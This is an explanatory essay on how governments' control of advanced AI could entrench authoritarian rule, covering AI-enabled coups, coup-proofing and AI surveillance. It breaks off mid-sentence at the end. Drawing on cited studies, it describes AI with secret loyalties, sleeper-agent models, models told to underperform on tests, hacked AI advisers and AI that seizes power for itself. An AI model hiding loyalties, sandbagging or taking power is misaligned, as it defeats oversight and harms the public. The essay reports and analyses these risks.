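# Government control of advanced AI and the risk of authoritarian rule

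## What it means for a state to hold advanced AI

Artificial intelligence could make political repression easier. A government with advanced AI may be able to watch more people, identify opponents earlier, and run its offices and armed forces with fewer staff, which would make its rulers harder to remove. The danger exists both in dictatorships that acquire the technology and in democracies whose leaders use it to escape the limits on their power. The size of the danger depends on which AI systems a government has, the terms on which it has them, and whether anyone can stop it from using them.

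*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which can write software, analyse documents and carry out long tasks on instruction. Narrower systems do specific tasks, such as recognising a face or a number plate, or estimating how likely a person is to commit fraud. Most of the evidence on how governments use AI on their citizens concerns these narrower systems, whereas arguments about coups and permanent dictatorship mostly concern frontier models, often ones more capable than any now in use.

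### The parts of a capability

A state that "has AI" has some combination of model weights, compute, skilled staff, data on its population and the power to deploy AI, though few states have all five.

*Model weights* are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Developers of closed models keep the weights private and let customers reach the model through an interface, while an open-weight model is one that anyone may download, run and modify. Any government can get good weights for free, but running them is harder. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot announced as an open-weight model in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes, so just holding them requires the memory of about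 35 Nvidia H100 chips. Laos, one of three Southeast Asian countries without a final AI strategy according to the OECD's *Transitioning ASEAN towards the AI era*, could download weights like these but would still need the chips to run them.

*Compute* means the chips and data centres needed to train and run models. A country can host plenty of compute that its government has little ability to use. The policy institute Pacific Forum describes a large Malaysian data centre, full of advanced Nvidia servers, that the local company YTL developed with China's GDS and that serves foreign clients. Asia Times, citing the Financial Times, reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train models in Southeast Asian data centres. Malaysia's government has some control over the chips, since it has required a permit for the export or transit of high-performance US chips since July 2025, according to the commentary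 site Fulcrum, but the permits don't give it a model. Owning chips doesn't necessarily mean using them either. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on.

Britain has *skilled staff* but no frontier model. The government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking abilities of frontier models since 2023. Its specialists built simulated company networks in which a model must chain together up to 32 steps of an attack, which they estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. But the most capable models they test are closed, and the developers keep the weights.

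Russia shows the opposite imbalance. It has *data on the population*, including facial images and administrative records, but almost no part in frontier training. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) follows six AI systems from conception to use, one each in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. It identifies the pooling of administrative data for police work and political punishment as one of the features that enable authoritarian practice. Its Russian case is Sfera, the Moscow metro's face-recognition system. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used in frontier training.

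The *power to deploy* is political. It is the authority and organisation to use a system on real people. Denmark keeps a civil register of its residents and can afford most products on the market, but its ministers answer to a parliament and courts that can stop them. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the V-Dem Institute's yearly survey, places Denmark among the three countries with the highest scores for liberal democracy. A government with worse software, but no parliament or courts able to stop it, may do far more harm.

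### Four ways to hold AI

Governments come by these parts in different ways, and the practical difference lies in who can cut them off.

A government *owns* a model when it has the weights and runs them on machines it controls. Outsiders then can't see how the government uses the model or switch it off. Any state with enough chips can own an open-weight model in this sense. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model, and anyone who has the weights can often undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Companies own the models at the frontier. A state could take their place by building its own model or by absorbing theirs. *Extreme power concentration*, an analysis by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes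 a scenario of the second kind, in which the US government fears that China will overtake it and puts all American AI development under one classified council.

A state may instead *command the firm* that owns the model, through law, licences, shares or threats. The firm keeps the weights and the engineers, but officials decide what it builds and whom it serves. Its employees may still refuse, resign or talk to the press, an obstacle that outright ownership can remove.

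*Earlier or exclusive access* leaves the firm independent but gives the government access that others lack. The US government sees some models before their release. AISI describes the months between a closed model and its open-weight equivalent as time for defenders of computer networks to prepare. A government that wanted to attack could also use those months, which would put its own courts, journalists and opposition parties at a disadvantage, as well as its foreign rivals.

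Most governments are *customers*. They pay to send queries to a closed model, or they buy a finished product such as a safe city system, which combines networked cameras, recognition software and a police command centre. A customer depends on the seller, who can monitor a hosted model and close the account. Cheap open-weight models reduce that dependence. In AISI's tests, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, a closed American model, and $1.19 with the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. A ministry that dislikes its supplier's terms can now download a substitute if the job does not need the best model.

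### Autocracy, hybrid regimes and entrenchment

An *autocracy* is a system in which voters cannot remove the rulers through free and fair elections. A *hybrid regime* holds real elections, but incumbents, courts or the army tilt them heavily. *Totalitarianism* is an extreme form of autocracy in which the rulers try to control all of society, including work, belief and private life. The political scientist Juan Linz, on whom Sania and colleagues draw, defined ordinary authoritarian rule partly by the limited pluralism it allows, which a totalitarian government tries to eliminate.

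At the end of 2025, V-Dem counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies, and 74% of the world's people lived in the autocracies.

| Type | What defines it | Countries | In Southeast Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections for the executive | 35 | Laos, Myanmar, Vietnam |
| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections, but too little freedom or fairness | 57 | Cambodia, Indonesia, Philippines, Singapore, Thailand |
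| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections, with satisfactory freedom of speech and association | 56 | Malaysia, Timor-Leste |
| Liberal democracy | The same, plus courts and a legislature that constrain the executive | 31 | None |

V-Dem does not rate Brunei, an absolute monarchy, and has no hybrid category. The nearest equivalents are its electoral autocracies and a "grey zone" of 21 countries so close to the line between autocracy and democracy that measurement error could put them on either side. Indonesia is just below that line and Malaysia just above it. Depending on how the grey-zone countries are classified, the number of autocracies could range from 84 to 105.

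Of the two countries that matter most for frontier AI, China is a closed autocracy, and the United States lost its rating as a liberal democracy in 2025, for the first time in over 50 years. Nord and colleagues find that their measure of the US legislature's constraints on the president fell by a third that year. American elections have remained sound so far by their measures.

*Entrenchment* means a lasting drop in the chance that anyone removes a ruler or regime. It is separate from how harsh the regime is. Few autocracies now begin to democratise, but by V-Dem's count about 70% of those attempts succeed. If AI entrenched rulers, fewer autocracies would begin to democratise, or fewer attempts would succeed. The extreme case is stable totalitarianism, which is total control of a society that lasts for centuries or forever.

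A regime's type does not determine how its agencies behave. Sania and colleagues therefore treat authoritarianism as a set of practices as well as a form of government, and look for things like the erosion of oversight, safeguards that exist only on paper, and intimidation of people before they act. They expected the features that enable these practices to differ sharply between regimes, but found them in both democracies and autocracies, in different mixtures. The researchers studied six cases, which they picked partly because public documents in English described them. These are enough to show that the practices occur in both kinds of state, but not how common they are in either.

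### Who holds frontier AI in late 2026

A few American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, hold the most advanced AI. According to the research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index of capability, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with a gap that ranged from four to 14 months.

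Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the American frontier models are closed, as The Decoder reports. This makes the lag of open-weight models the most useful single number for judging what other governments can get. Estimates vary with the test:

- Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its general index.
- On hacking ability the gap was six to seven months in October, in figures from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.
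- AISI found four to seven months on hacking in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025.
- The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind across its suite of tests in the spring.

Kimi K3 briefly made all of these estimates of the gap look too long. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to 12 months behind on the most dangerous hacking capabilities, and that Moonshot's model arrived ten weeks later. A day after its announcement, it ranked third on one independent index. The evidence on hacking was thinner, because CAISI based its preliminary estimate for Kimi K3 on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. Epoch AI's October figure, which is based on a different Chinese model, suggests that a half-year gap in hacking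 remains. All these comparisons leave out models the companies have built but not released, so the gap to the best existing models is probably larger than the gap to the best published ones.

Compute is distributed less evenly across countries than good models are. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world total at the end of 2025. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the largest American one. A government outside the United States can expect to own, within a year, a model about as good as today's best published ones, but it will run far fewer copies.

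No Southeast Asian state holds frontier AI, although Singapore leads the region in AI readiness. The OECD describes AI technologies as concentrated in the United States and China. Southeast Asian governments buy AI, download it or host chips that belong to others.

### How this differs from rogue AI and from corporate power

Much of the writing on catastrophic AI risk concerns *misalignment*, in which a system pursues goals that its makers did not intend. But when a government uses AI for repression, the system may be doing exactly what its owner wants. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes misalignment from this kind of use for that reason, and notes that the two may call for different safeguards.

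*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group of people could seize power by using AI for work that once needed many willing people. Tom Davidson introduced the study by comparing this danger with that of AI itself seizing power.

| Step | AI takeover | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People develop superhuman AI | People develop superhuman AI |
| 2 | The AI is misaligned and seeks power | A small group controls the AI |
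| 3 | The AI seizes power for itself | The AI seizes power for the group |

Tight security against insiders helps prevent both a takeover by AI and a coup by people who use AI. Audits that look for hidden goals in a model can also find a hidden loyalty to its maker. But making a model obey its operator more reliably reduces the danger of a takeover and may increase the danger of a coup, since someone who plans a coup needs forces that obey. Both dangers can also arise together, because a leader who replaces officials with AI systems removes the people who might have noticed the systems going wrong.

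Davidson and colleagues write about AI that outperforms the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. No one has yet carried out a coup with such AI, and the case for expecting one rests on reasoning about how it could happen.

Companies could also gather this sort of power. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson named three routes: a coup that turns a country's existing military against its government, a private group that builds its own armed forces, and elected leaders who use AI to dismantle the checks on them. Only the second starts wholly outside the state. In practice, company and state may be hard to separate. In the 80,000 Hours scenario, the leading company takes three of the nine seats on the government's AI council and supplies its security systems and AI advisers, and within a few years the council does what the company's executives want.

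A government already has police, prisons and an army, along with a legal claim to use them, whereas a company that wanted to coerce a population would first have to build a force, buy one or capture someone else's. A government can therefore do serious harm with AI well below the frontier. A police force that already makes political arrests, for example, can do such harm with a camera network that recognises faces.

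## How AI could free rulers from needing people's cooperation

No ruler governs alone. Soldiers, police officers, judges, clerks and tax collectors carry out a government's decisions, and any of them can refuse, work slowly, leak documents or change sides. The main argument for why advanced AI might strengthen autocracy is that AI could do their work instead. It has three premises and a conclusion:

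1. Rulers depend on the cooperation of many people, who can withhold it.
2. AI will be able to do the work of those people.
3. AI obeys whoever controls it.
4. So AI would let fewer people control the state.

Davidson and colleagues make a detailed case for this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Political scientists have studied rulers' dependence on others for decades, mostly by researching coups and how governments prevent them. The evidence is thinner for claims about what AI will be able to do and whom it will obey, because these are predictions.

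### The people a ruler needs

A ruler's *supporting coalition* is the set of people whose backing the ruler needs to stay in office. In a democracy it includes a large share of the voters. In an autocracy it may be a family, a tribe, a party or the officer corps, but even a small coalition needs enough people to police everyone else.

Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, estimated how many people that takes. An orderly country may need only about two police officers per 1,000 people, roughly the American figure at the time. A country with serious internal conflict may need as many as 20 members of the security forces per 1,000, as in Northern Ireland. Quinlivan compared these figures with what a "community of trust", a group with ties of family, tribe or religion, could supply. The Alawites, the religious minority at the core of Syria's government, made up about 12% of its population. If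 every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, there would have been 13.7 of them per 1,000 Syrians. The same method, with Quinlivan's population figures, gives these results for other groups:

| Group | Share of the country's population | Men aged 20–39 per 1,000 people in the country |
|---|---|---|
| Sunni Arabs, Iraq | 20% | 27.8 |
| Alawites, Syria | 12% | 13.7 |
| Al-Saud family, Saudi Arabia | 0.2% | 0.3 |
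| Al-Bu Nasir (Saddam Hussein's tribe), Iraq | 0.1% | 0.1 |

A large minority could police a country by itself if nearly all its young men worked full-time as police, but a ruling family is too small to do so. Rulers therefore recruit from outside the groups they trust most, and those recruits may turn on them. AI could reduce the need for outside recruits. If it let each young man of the al-Saud family do the work of 20 officers, the family could supply the equivalent of about six officers per 1,000 people, which would be enough to police an orderly country but not one in open conflict.

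### Coups as coordination games

Soldiers are usually best placed to remove an autocrat. In *Seizing Power*, Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He treats a coup as a *coordination game*, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others will do.

Imagine two commanders, one who prefers the government and one who prefers the plotters. If they choose the same side, the one who prefers that side gets two points and the other gets one. If they choose opposite sides, they fight each other and both get nothing. Both backing the government and both backing the plotters are stable outcomes, because a commander who switched sides alone would lose points. The result depends less on what the commanders want than on what each expects the other to do.

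This helps explain why plotters rush to capture radio stations and announce they have already won. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson described how plotters with a tenth of the army could defeat a government that most of the army prefers. They seize the main buildings, threaten the key commanders and claim wide support. Officers who disagree stay quiet because they don't know how many others disagree. Another common tactic is to gather the senior officers, tell them everyone present has agreed to a coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects.

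The theory also fits some failed coups. During the Soviet coup attempt of August 1991, the plotters had much more force than Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance. Orbach (2017) recounts in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* that Yeltsin's side convinced the army and the public that the plot had little support. The plotters doubted that their troops would obey and called off their attack on the parliament.

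Orbach thinks Singh underrates ideology and civilians. In Japan in February 1936, the army's leaders were split over a revolt by junior officers until the emperor, whose authority even the rebels considered divine, ordered them to crush it. In Turkey in 2016, rebels captured a major television station and broadcast to the nation, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone, and angry crowds surrounded the tanks. Orbach also notes that seven of the eight coups Singh examined closely took place in Ghana. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, Beth Rabinowitz questions one of the Ghanaian cases, a 1967 attempt that collapsed when loyal mid-level officers arrested the plotters, which suggests that loyalty mattered more than messaging.

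Singh and his critics agree that a coup fails if too many people side against it, but they disagree about why officers choose a side.

### How rulers guard against their own forces

Rulers try to make coups harder, a practice called *coup-proofing*. Quinlivan found five common methods in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. Their rulers gave key posts to people with special loyalties, built a second armed force beside the regular army, and set up several security agencies to watch the army and one another. They also encouraged professional skill in the regular army and paid for all these measures. Syria had 15 successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Assad took power in November 1970 and was still president when Quinlivan wrote almost three decades later.

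De Bruin (2021), in *6+1 Questions*, summarises her research on *counterbalancing*, the use of presidential guards, militarised police and other forces outside the military's command to keep the army in check. Her data cover 110 countries over 50 years. Coups were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced, but the rival forces also caused resentment in the army and made coup attempts more likely to turn into civil wars. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État* adds that coup attempts became more likely in the year after a ruler created a new force. De Bruin could not rule out that rulers create such forces because they already expect a coup. In the 16 attempts she studied closely, the rival force mattered mainly because its members had their own reasons to resist, since a new government might disband them.

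*The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, finds that successful coup-proofing bought rulers time but that the risk of a coup stayed high.

A ruler who adds a presidential guard depends on the guard as well as the army. An AI force might seem to remove this dependence, because it would have no officers with careers to protect. But De Bruin's findings suggest that the changeover could be dangerous for the ruler, because soldiers who learn that drones will soon replace them have a reason to act against the ruler while they still have weapons.

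### Fear, habit and oil money

Perhaps rulers need less cooperation than the argument assumes. Most people obey out of fear or habit, and coups have succeeded with only a few battalions. If a small armed minority can already rule everyone else, AI might not change much.

But fear works only while people expect the security forces to act, and that expectation can disappear quickly. The final crises of dictatorships that Bou Nassif studies in *Endgames* can last only a few days, as in Romania in December 1989, or a few weeks, as in Egypt in early 2011. Rulers also need more than forced obedience. Davidson told the AXRP podcast about a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back to a more democratic one, because it could not run the country without the rest of society. With capable enough AI, the military government might have replaced the people who refused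 to work with it.

Countries rich in oil or minerals show what can happen when a government stops needing its taxpayers. Political scientists call the resulting problems the *resource curse*. A government that earns its money from resources has less reason to bargain with citizens over taxes, and it often becomes less accountable to them. It can also spend the money on its own protection. *Build Barracks, Not Schools!* (Albrecht and Eibl, 2015) describes how rulers in the Middle East and North Africa have used such income to guard against coups since the mid-1970s.

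Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could have a similar effect to oil wealth. If a few AI companies produced much of a country's income, the government could tax them and would have less financial reason to care whether ordinary people prospered. The comparison is imperfect because AI companies need customers, who may include the citizens the government would like to ignore. But AI could also free rulers more than oil does, because rulers with oil money still need soldiers, who can mutiny, and advanced AI might replace soldiers as well as taxpayers.

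### Whether AI could do the work

Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 AI companies could afford to run millions or billions of copies of an AI system that outperforms human experts, each working around the clock. They assume the AI gets as much done per unit of computation as the human brain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as that done by people. For physical work, Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, a cost that could fall below $1 with mass production.

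AI can't yet replace soldiers or police officers, so rulers still need their cooperation. A soldier may have to search a house, guard prisoners, hold a street against a crowd and repair a vehicle in the same week. Davidson and colleagues accept that robots can't match people at every task without major technical progress, and that the dangers they describe require AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025.

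They reply that a leader can gain a lot from partial replacement. Governments often have legal powers that they barely use because they lack staff. With cheap AI labour, a tax agency that could once audit only a few people could audit every donor to an opposition party. Armed forces may also automate in stages, under pressure from rivals. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that military leaders will conclude that AI should replace human operators because it is faster and may be cheaper.

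This reply is stronger for office work than for physical enforcement. A leader could automate surveillance, paperwork and legal harassment long before robots can occupy a capital. Until then, the leader still needs people to make arrests and hold buildings, though perhaps fewer of them.

### What partial replacement does to the odds

Suppose a leader orders 20 military units to shut down a parliament, and the plan fails if even one refuses. If each unit has a 10% chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 obey is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If AI systems that always obey replace 15 of the units, only five can still refuse, and the chance rises to 0.9^5, or about 59%. The plan becomes almost five times as likely to work even though the remaining soldiers are no more willing to obey.

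Real refusals are not independent. If Singh is right, officers watch one another and try to join the winning side, so they tend to obey or refuse together. Suppose the plan looks likely to succeed nine times out of ten, and each unit then refuses with a probability of only 0.01. The tenth time, the plan looks doomed, and each unit refuses with a probability of 0.91. The average chance of refusal is still 0.1, but the results are very different from those with independent refusals. They also depend on whether the leader needs all 20 units or only 15.

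| Refusals | Units that must obey | Chance of success with 20 human units | Chance with 5 human and 15 AI units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | All 20 | 12% | 59% |
| Linked | All 20 | 74% | 86% |
| Independent | At least 15 | 99% | 100% |
| Linked | At least 15 | 90% | 100% |

If units tend to obey or refuse together and every unit must obey, AI improves the odds that an order is carried out much less than the simple calculation suggests, because a human army would usually carry it out anyway. The leader's main fear is that almost every unit will refuse at once. If 15 units are enough to carry out the order, the AI units remove that danger completely.

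Replacing some soldiers with AI could also change how the rest behave. If they see 15 units obey, they have more reason to expect the plan to succeed and less reason to resist.

However, AI units may also fail together. If all 15 run the same model, they count as a single unit with a 10% chance of refusing or breaking down. If the plan needs every unit and the five human units refuse independently, the chance of success is 0.9^6, or about 53%. If the plan needs only 15 units, the chance is 90%, no better than with the human army whose refusals are linked. The leader's gain therefore depends heavily on how reliably the AI obeys.

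### Three sources of danger

Davidson and colleagues identify three features of advanced AI that could make coups more likely, even in established democracies.

The most direct way is an *AI workforce loyal to one leader*. A ruler has to earn and keep the loyalty of human staff, but a developer could build AI systems to follow one person's instructions. Davidson and colleagues do not expect this to happen automatically, because lawmakers, engineers and the public will press for systems that follow the law, but they worry about how leaders could get around that pressure. In one of their scenarios, a country rushes to buy robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. The designers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which comes first if they conflict.

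AI could also have *secret loyalties*, meaning that it would appear to serve the institution using it, and pass that institution's tests, while working for someone else. Researchers have already built demonstration models, known as sleeper agents, that hide their goals until they can act on them. Davidson and colleagues judged in 2025 that secretly giving a prominent model such a loyalty would be very hard because it would take a lot of technical work. That could change once AI does most AI research. A chief executive could order an AI workforce to put a secret loyalty into the next generation of models, which would then put it into the generation after that. Armed forces might eventually buy weapons that run on these models. Outside auditors might miss the loyalty if their own AI were weaker than the company's, or if they could not inspect the training data.

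The remaining danger is *exclusive access* to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons design. Several developments could concentrate access. Rising costs reduce the number of companies that can compete, and a company whose AI speeds up its own research may pull far ahead. A government might also merge the leading projects for security reasons. Within a project, managers may restrict dangerous capabilities to a few senior people, and automation may replace the researchers who would otherwise have used them. Those senior people could hide the model's capabilities by telling it to perform badly on tests.

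These dangers reinforce one another. In another scenario, a fictional official named Nathan Reeves runs a centralised American AI project. He replaces its researchers with AI systems that obey only him, and those systems build a secret loyalty to him into every later model. The armed forces deploy the models, and when the president moves towards war, Reeves sends combat robots to surround the White House.

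### Routes to a coup

The study describes four ways to seize power with military AI, as well as conventional routes that AI could make easier.

| Route | What happens | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed chain of command | Military AI follows one leader's orders, even illegal ones | Autonomous weapons in wide use |
| Secret loyalty | Military AI turns out to serve someone outside the chain of command | Autonomous weapons in wide use, and a loyalty that testers missed |
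| Hacking | A small group disables some military systems and takes over others | Autonomous weapons in wide use, and a large lead in hacking |
| Secret build-up | A group designs and makes its own robots or drones | A large lead in weapons research, and automated factories |
| Conventional coup or gradual takeover | Officers or an elected leader use AI for strategy, propaganda, surveillance or legal attacks | No autonomous weapons |

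Davidson and colleagues argue that if one AI project's models designed most of a country's weapons in a hurry, those weapons might share the same flaws. This could make the hacking route less far-fetched than it may sound, even though an attacker would have to break into many systems at once.

AI could help plotters stage a military coup without robot soldiers if officers rely on it for advice. In one scenario, most of the armed forces use the same AI adviser. Plotters hack it and use it to tell every officer at the same time that the coup already has the army's support. In Singh's terms, this is like capturing a radio station, but one that each officer consults privately and trusts.

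An elected leader could take power more slowly through an *executive coup*, weakening the courts, the legislature and other checks until none of them can stop the leader. Davidson gave AXRP the example of Venezuela, which was a democracy for decades in the 20th century but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. He thinks executive coups are the more likely danger in mature democracies, where soldiers expect one another to obey the constitution. A leader with much better AI than the opposition could plan each step more skilfully and would need fewer officials to carry it out.

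AI could matter even more after a coup. Strikes and civil disobedience work because a government needs the people who take part. If AI could do their jobs, the new rulers could ignore them and later replace their own allies with AI too. Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards but acknowledge that a powerful leader might remove many of them.

The study's scenarios are illustrations, and it does not estimate how likely any of them is. The conventional routes require the fewest new inventions. The others depend on autonomous weapons that armed forces have not yet deployed on the scale required, or on a research lead that no company or government has shown it has.

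### Whether the AI would obey

People sometimes refuse terrible orders or talk their superiors out of them. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet naval officer Vasili Arkhipov persuaded a submarine captain, who wrongly believed war had begun, not to launch a nuclear torpedo. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* asks whether AI systems that control dangerous weapons could allow for this kind of disobedience.

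Some developers want their models to be able to refuse. Anthropic trains Claude partly on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values and behaviour the company intends. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the *California Law Review*, highlights a passage that compares Claude with a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. Under that passage, Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic makes the request. If such training worked, it could protect the public better than human conscience does, because one model's refusal would stop 15 units at once in the example above.

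However, whoever trains the model can change what it refuses. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that it is too early for Anthropic to make the document hard to amend. Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, objects to calling it a constitution, because a constitution limits a ruler's power in order to protect the ruled, which Anthropic's document does not set out to do. A ruler could also choose another model, or retrain an open-weight one to stop refusing.

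Legality can also be hard to judge. In a constitutional crisis, a court may call an order illegal while the president insists it is lawful. Designers may not want a weapon to settle that dispute by itself, but a weapon programmed to treat every presidential order as lawful offers no protection against illegal ones. According to Davidson and colleagues, militaries in 2025 designed their AI systems to follow instructions and left human operators responsible for obeying the law.

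*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) makes nearly the opposite objection, that rulers will not be able to rely on AI at all. Authoritarian governments control officials partly through fear, but an AI system has no career, family or freedom to lose, so the ruler cannot punish it. It may behave unpredictably, break the law or undermine the regime. Automation would also put more citizens out of work and give them reason to be angry. On this view, AI makes authoritarian states less secure in the long run.

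That may be true of today's imperfect training methods, but fear is not the only way to get obedience. A developer can test a model many times and retrain it when it disobeys, which no ruler can do with a general. Unreliable AI would not necessarily protect the public either. Davidson and colleagues point out that someone might stage a coup with AI that only appears loyal. The coup could succeed until the AI seized power for itself.

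### Depending on engineers and suppliers instead

A ruler who replaces generals with AI will need engineers to maintain it, companies to supply models and chips, and workers to keep the data centres running. These people could gain the leverage the generals lost. If a company can build secret loyalties into its models, a ruler who buys them also has good reason to fear the company.

AI could let a ruler depend on far fewer people. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is mainly concerned about autonomous weapons because a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. A ruler can watch, pay and threaten a few hundred engineers more easily than a few hundred thousand soldiers. AI might also take over much of the engineering, though the ruler would then need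 some way to check its work.

If a ruler depends on fewer people, each of them can have more power over the ruler. If one engineer can disable every drone, that engineer matters more to the ruler than any single colonel did. The ruler might divide the work between rival teams or suppliers, much as earlier rulers used presidential guards to counterbalance their armies. But each rival would need enough access to be useful, and that access could help it betray the ruler. A government that buys its AI from abroad would also depend on some people its police cannot reach.

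## Surveillance and the prediction of dissent

Watching a population used to take large numbers of informers, clerks and patrol officers, and governments have already automated part of that work. The automated systems are much better at finding a person the police already want than at predicting which people, out of millions, will organise against the government. Most disagreement about how much AI helps repression is about prediction.

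### How the parts combine to find a person

Suppose the police want to know who attended a protest and where those people are now. A system that joins cameras, identity records and phone data can find out in six steps:

1. Cameras film the crowd, and software picks out each face.
2. A neural network turns each face into a list of numbers. Its developers have trained it to give similar lists for two photos of the same person and different lists for different people.
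3. The software compares each list with those it has made from identity-card or passport photos, and reports a match if two are similar enough.
4. The match gives the police a name and an identity number, which they look up in other records to find an address, a car, an employer and a phone number.
5. The phone company's records show which masts the phone has connected to, and so roughly where its owner has been, as well as which numbers the owner has called.
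6. The police put the person on a watch list, and the system alerts them the next time that face or number plate appears on camera.

The identity database matters as much as the cameras. Without it, the software could show that the same person had attended two protests, but could not identify them. A search can start from a document instead of a face, as it does at the army's checkpoints in Myanmar.

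Face-recognition searches produce more mistaken matches as the database grows. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao et al., 2023) describes a 2018 contract in which a police department in China's Heilongjiang province ordered a face-recognition system to cover at least 30 million people. If such a system wrongly matched one pair of faces in a million, each search would turn up about 30 wrong people.

Phone records help the police narrow down a list of suspects, and can even identify someone whose face is covered. Suppose cameras film a masked person on three street corners on different days, and phone records list 3,000 of the city's million phones near each corner at the time. If people moved around at random, there would be only about a 3% chance of any phone appearing on all three lists by coincidence. A phone that does appear on all three probably belongs to the masked person or a companion. Real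 movements overlap more, since the same crowd may go to several protests, but each further sighting can rule out more phones.

Moscow's Sfera shows how such a system can grow out of an ordinary public service. It began as a way for metro passengers to pay their fares, and it draws on passport databases and local government records. Sania and colleagues report that by 2022 police had detained 141 residents for taking part in protests after Sfera identified them. Many past protesters also said that police arrested them ahead of large holidays, before any protest had begun. Such preventive arrests require little prediction, because police need only a list of past protesters and reliable face matching.

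The best-documented Chinese system is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) in Xinjiang, the western region where most of the country's Uyghur minority live. It gathers people's medical, biometric, location, and electricity or water records, their digital communications, and data on second-hand cars. Officials can add reports of religious behaviour, such as donations to a mosque. According to the investigations that Sania and colleagues cite, the software that collects this data is advanced, but the rules for choosing whom to detain are simple. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) gives a slightly different account, in which the platform sometimes prompts officials to act on uncertain probabilities. Both accounts may be right about different parts of the platform, but neither describes it as accurately predicting who will rebel.

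*Toward Resisting AI Enabled Authoritarianism* (Friend, Reid and colleagues, 2025) argues that city-wide face recognition, automated removal of online posts and "pre-crime" software share four features: they take in huge amounts of data, reach conclusions by methods no one can inspect, decide automatically and leave humans out. Xinjiang's platform clearly has the first feature, but it fits the other three less well, because anyone can follow its simple rules, and officials still enter reports and carry out detentions.

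### What language models add

Cameras and phone records show where people go and whom they meet, but not much about what they think. People's messages show more, but reading them takes time. Without language models, police can search for forbidden words, which misses coded language and flags jokes, or have officers read a small sample.

Language models could let a government read everyone's messages instead of a sample. As a rough estimate, suppose 100 million people each write 600 words of messages a day. An officer who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours could cover 200 people, so reading everything would take half a million officers. A language model would have to process about 80 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would cost $8,000 a day at an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens. A government could afford this even if the true cost were 100 times higher.

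A language model can also use context. In China's protests of November 2022, people held up blank sheets of paper because a blank sheet had no words to censor. A keyword filter would find no banned words in a message about bringing paper to a crossroads at eight o'clock, but a model that reads the whole conversation might work out what the paper is for. The model could also summarise a person's records for an officer, or turn an officer's question in everyday language into a database search.

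*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* examines seven kinds of request to a language model, each based on an ability that existing surveillance systems need. These abilities include recognising faces, mapping people's social connections and choosing targets for disinformation. The paper also cites an OpenAI report, "Operation Peer Review", on how people close to a government might use language models to develop surveillance tools.

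Predicting dissent from private messages requires access to their text. A government can order a messaging company to hand over what it stores, but if the messages are end-to-end encrypted, only the sender and recipient can read them, and the company has nothing readable to hand over. The police would then need access to the phone itself. Even with the text, a model that interprets every message correctly may still predict poorly who will act, because many people who complain about the government in private never do anything about it.

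### What facial recognition did in China

Beraja and colleagues investigated whether police in China bought facial recognition in response to unrest, whether it worked, and what the purchases did for the companies that sold it. They combined three sources of data:
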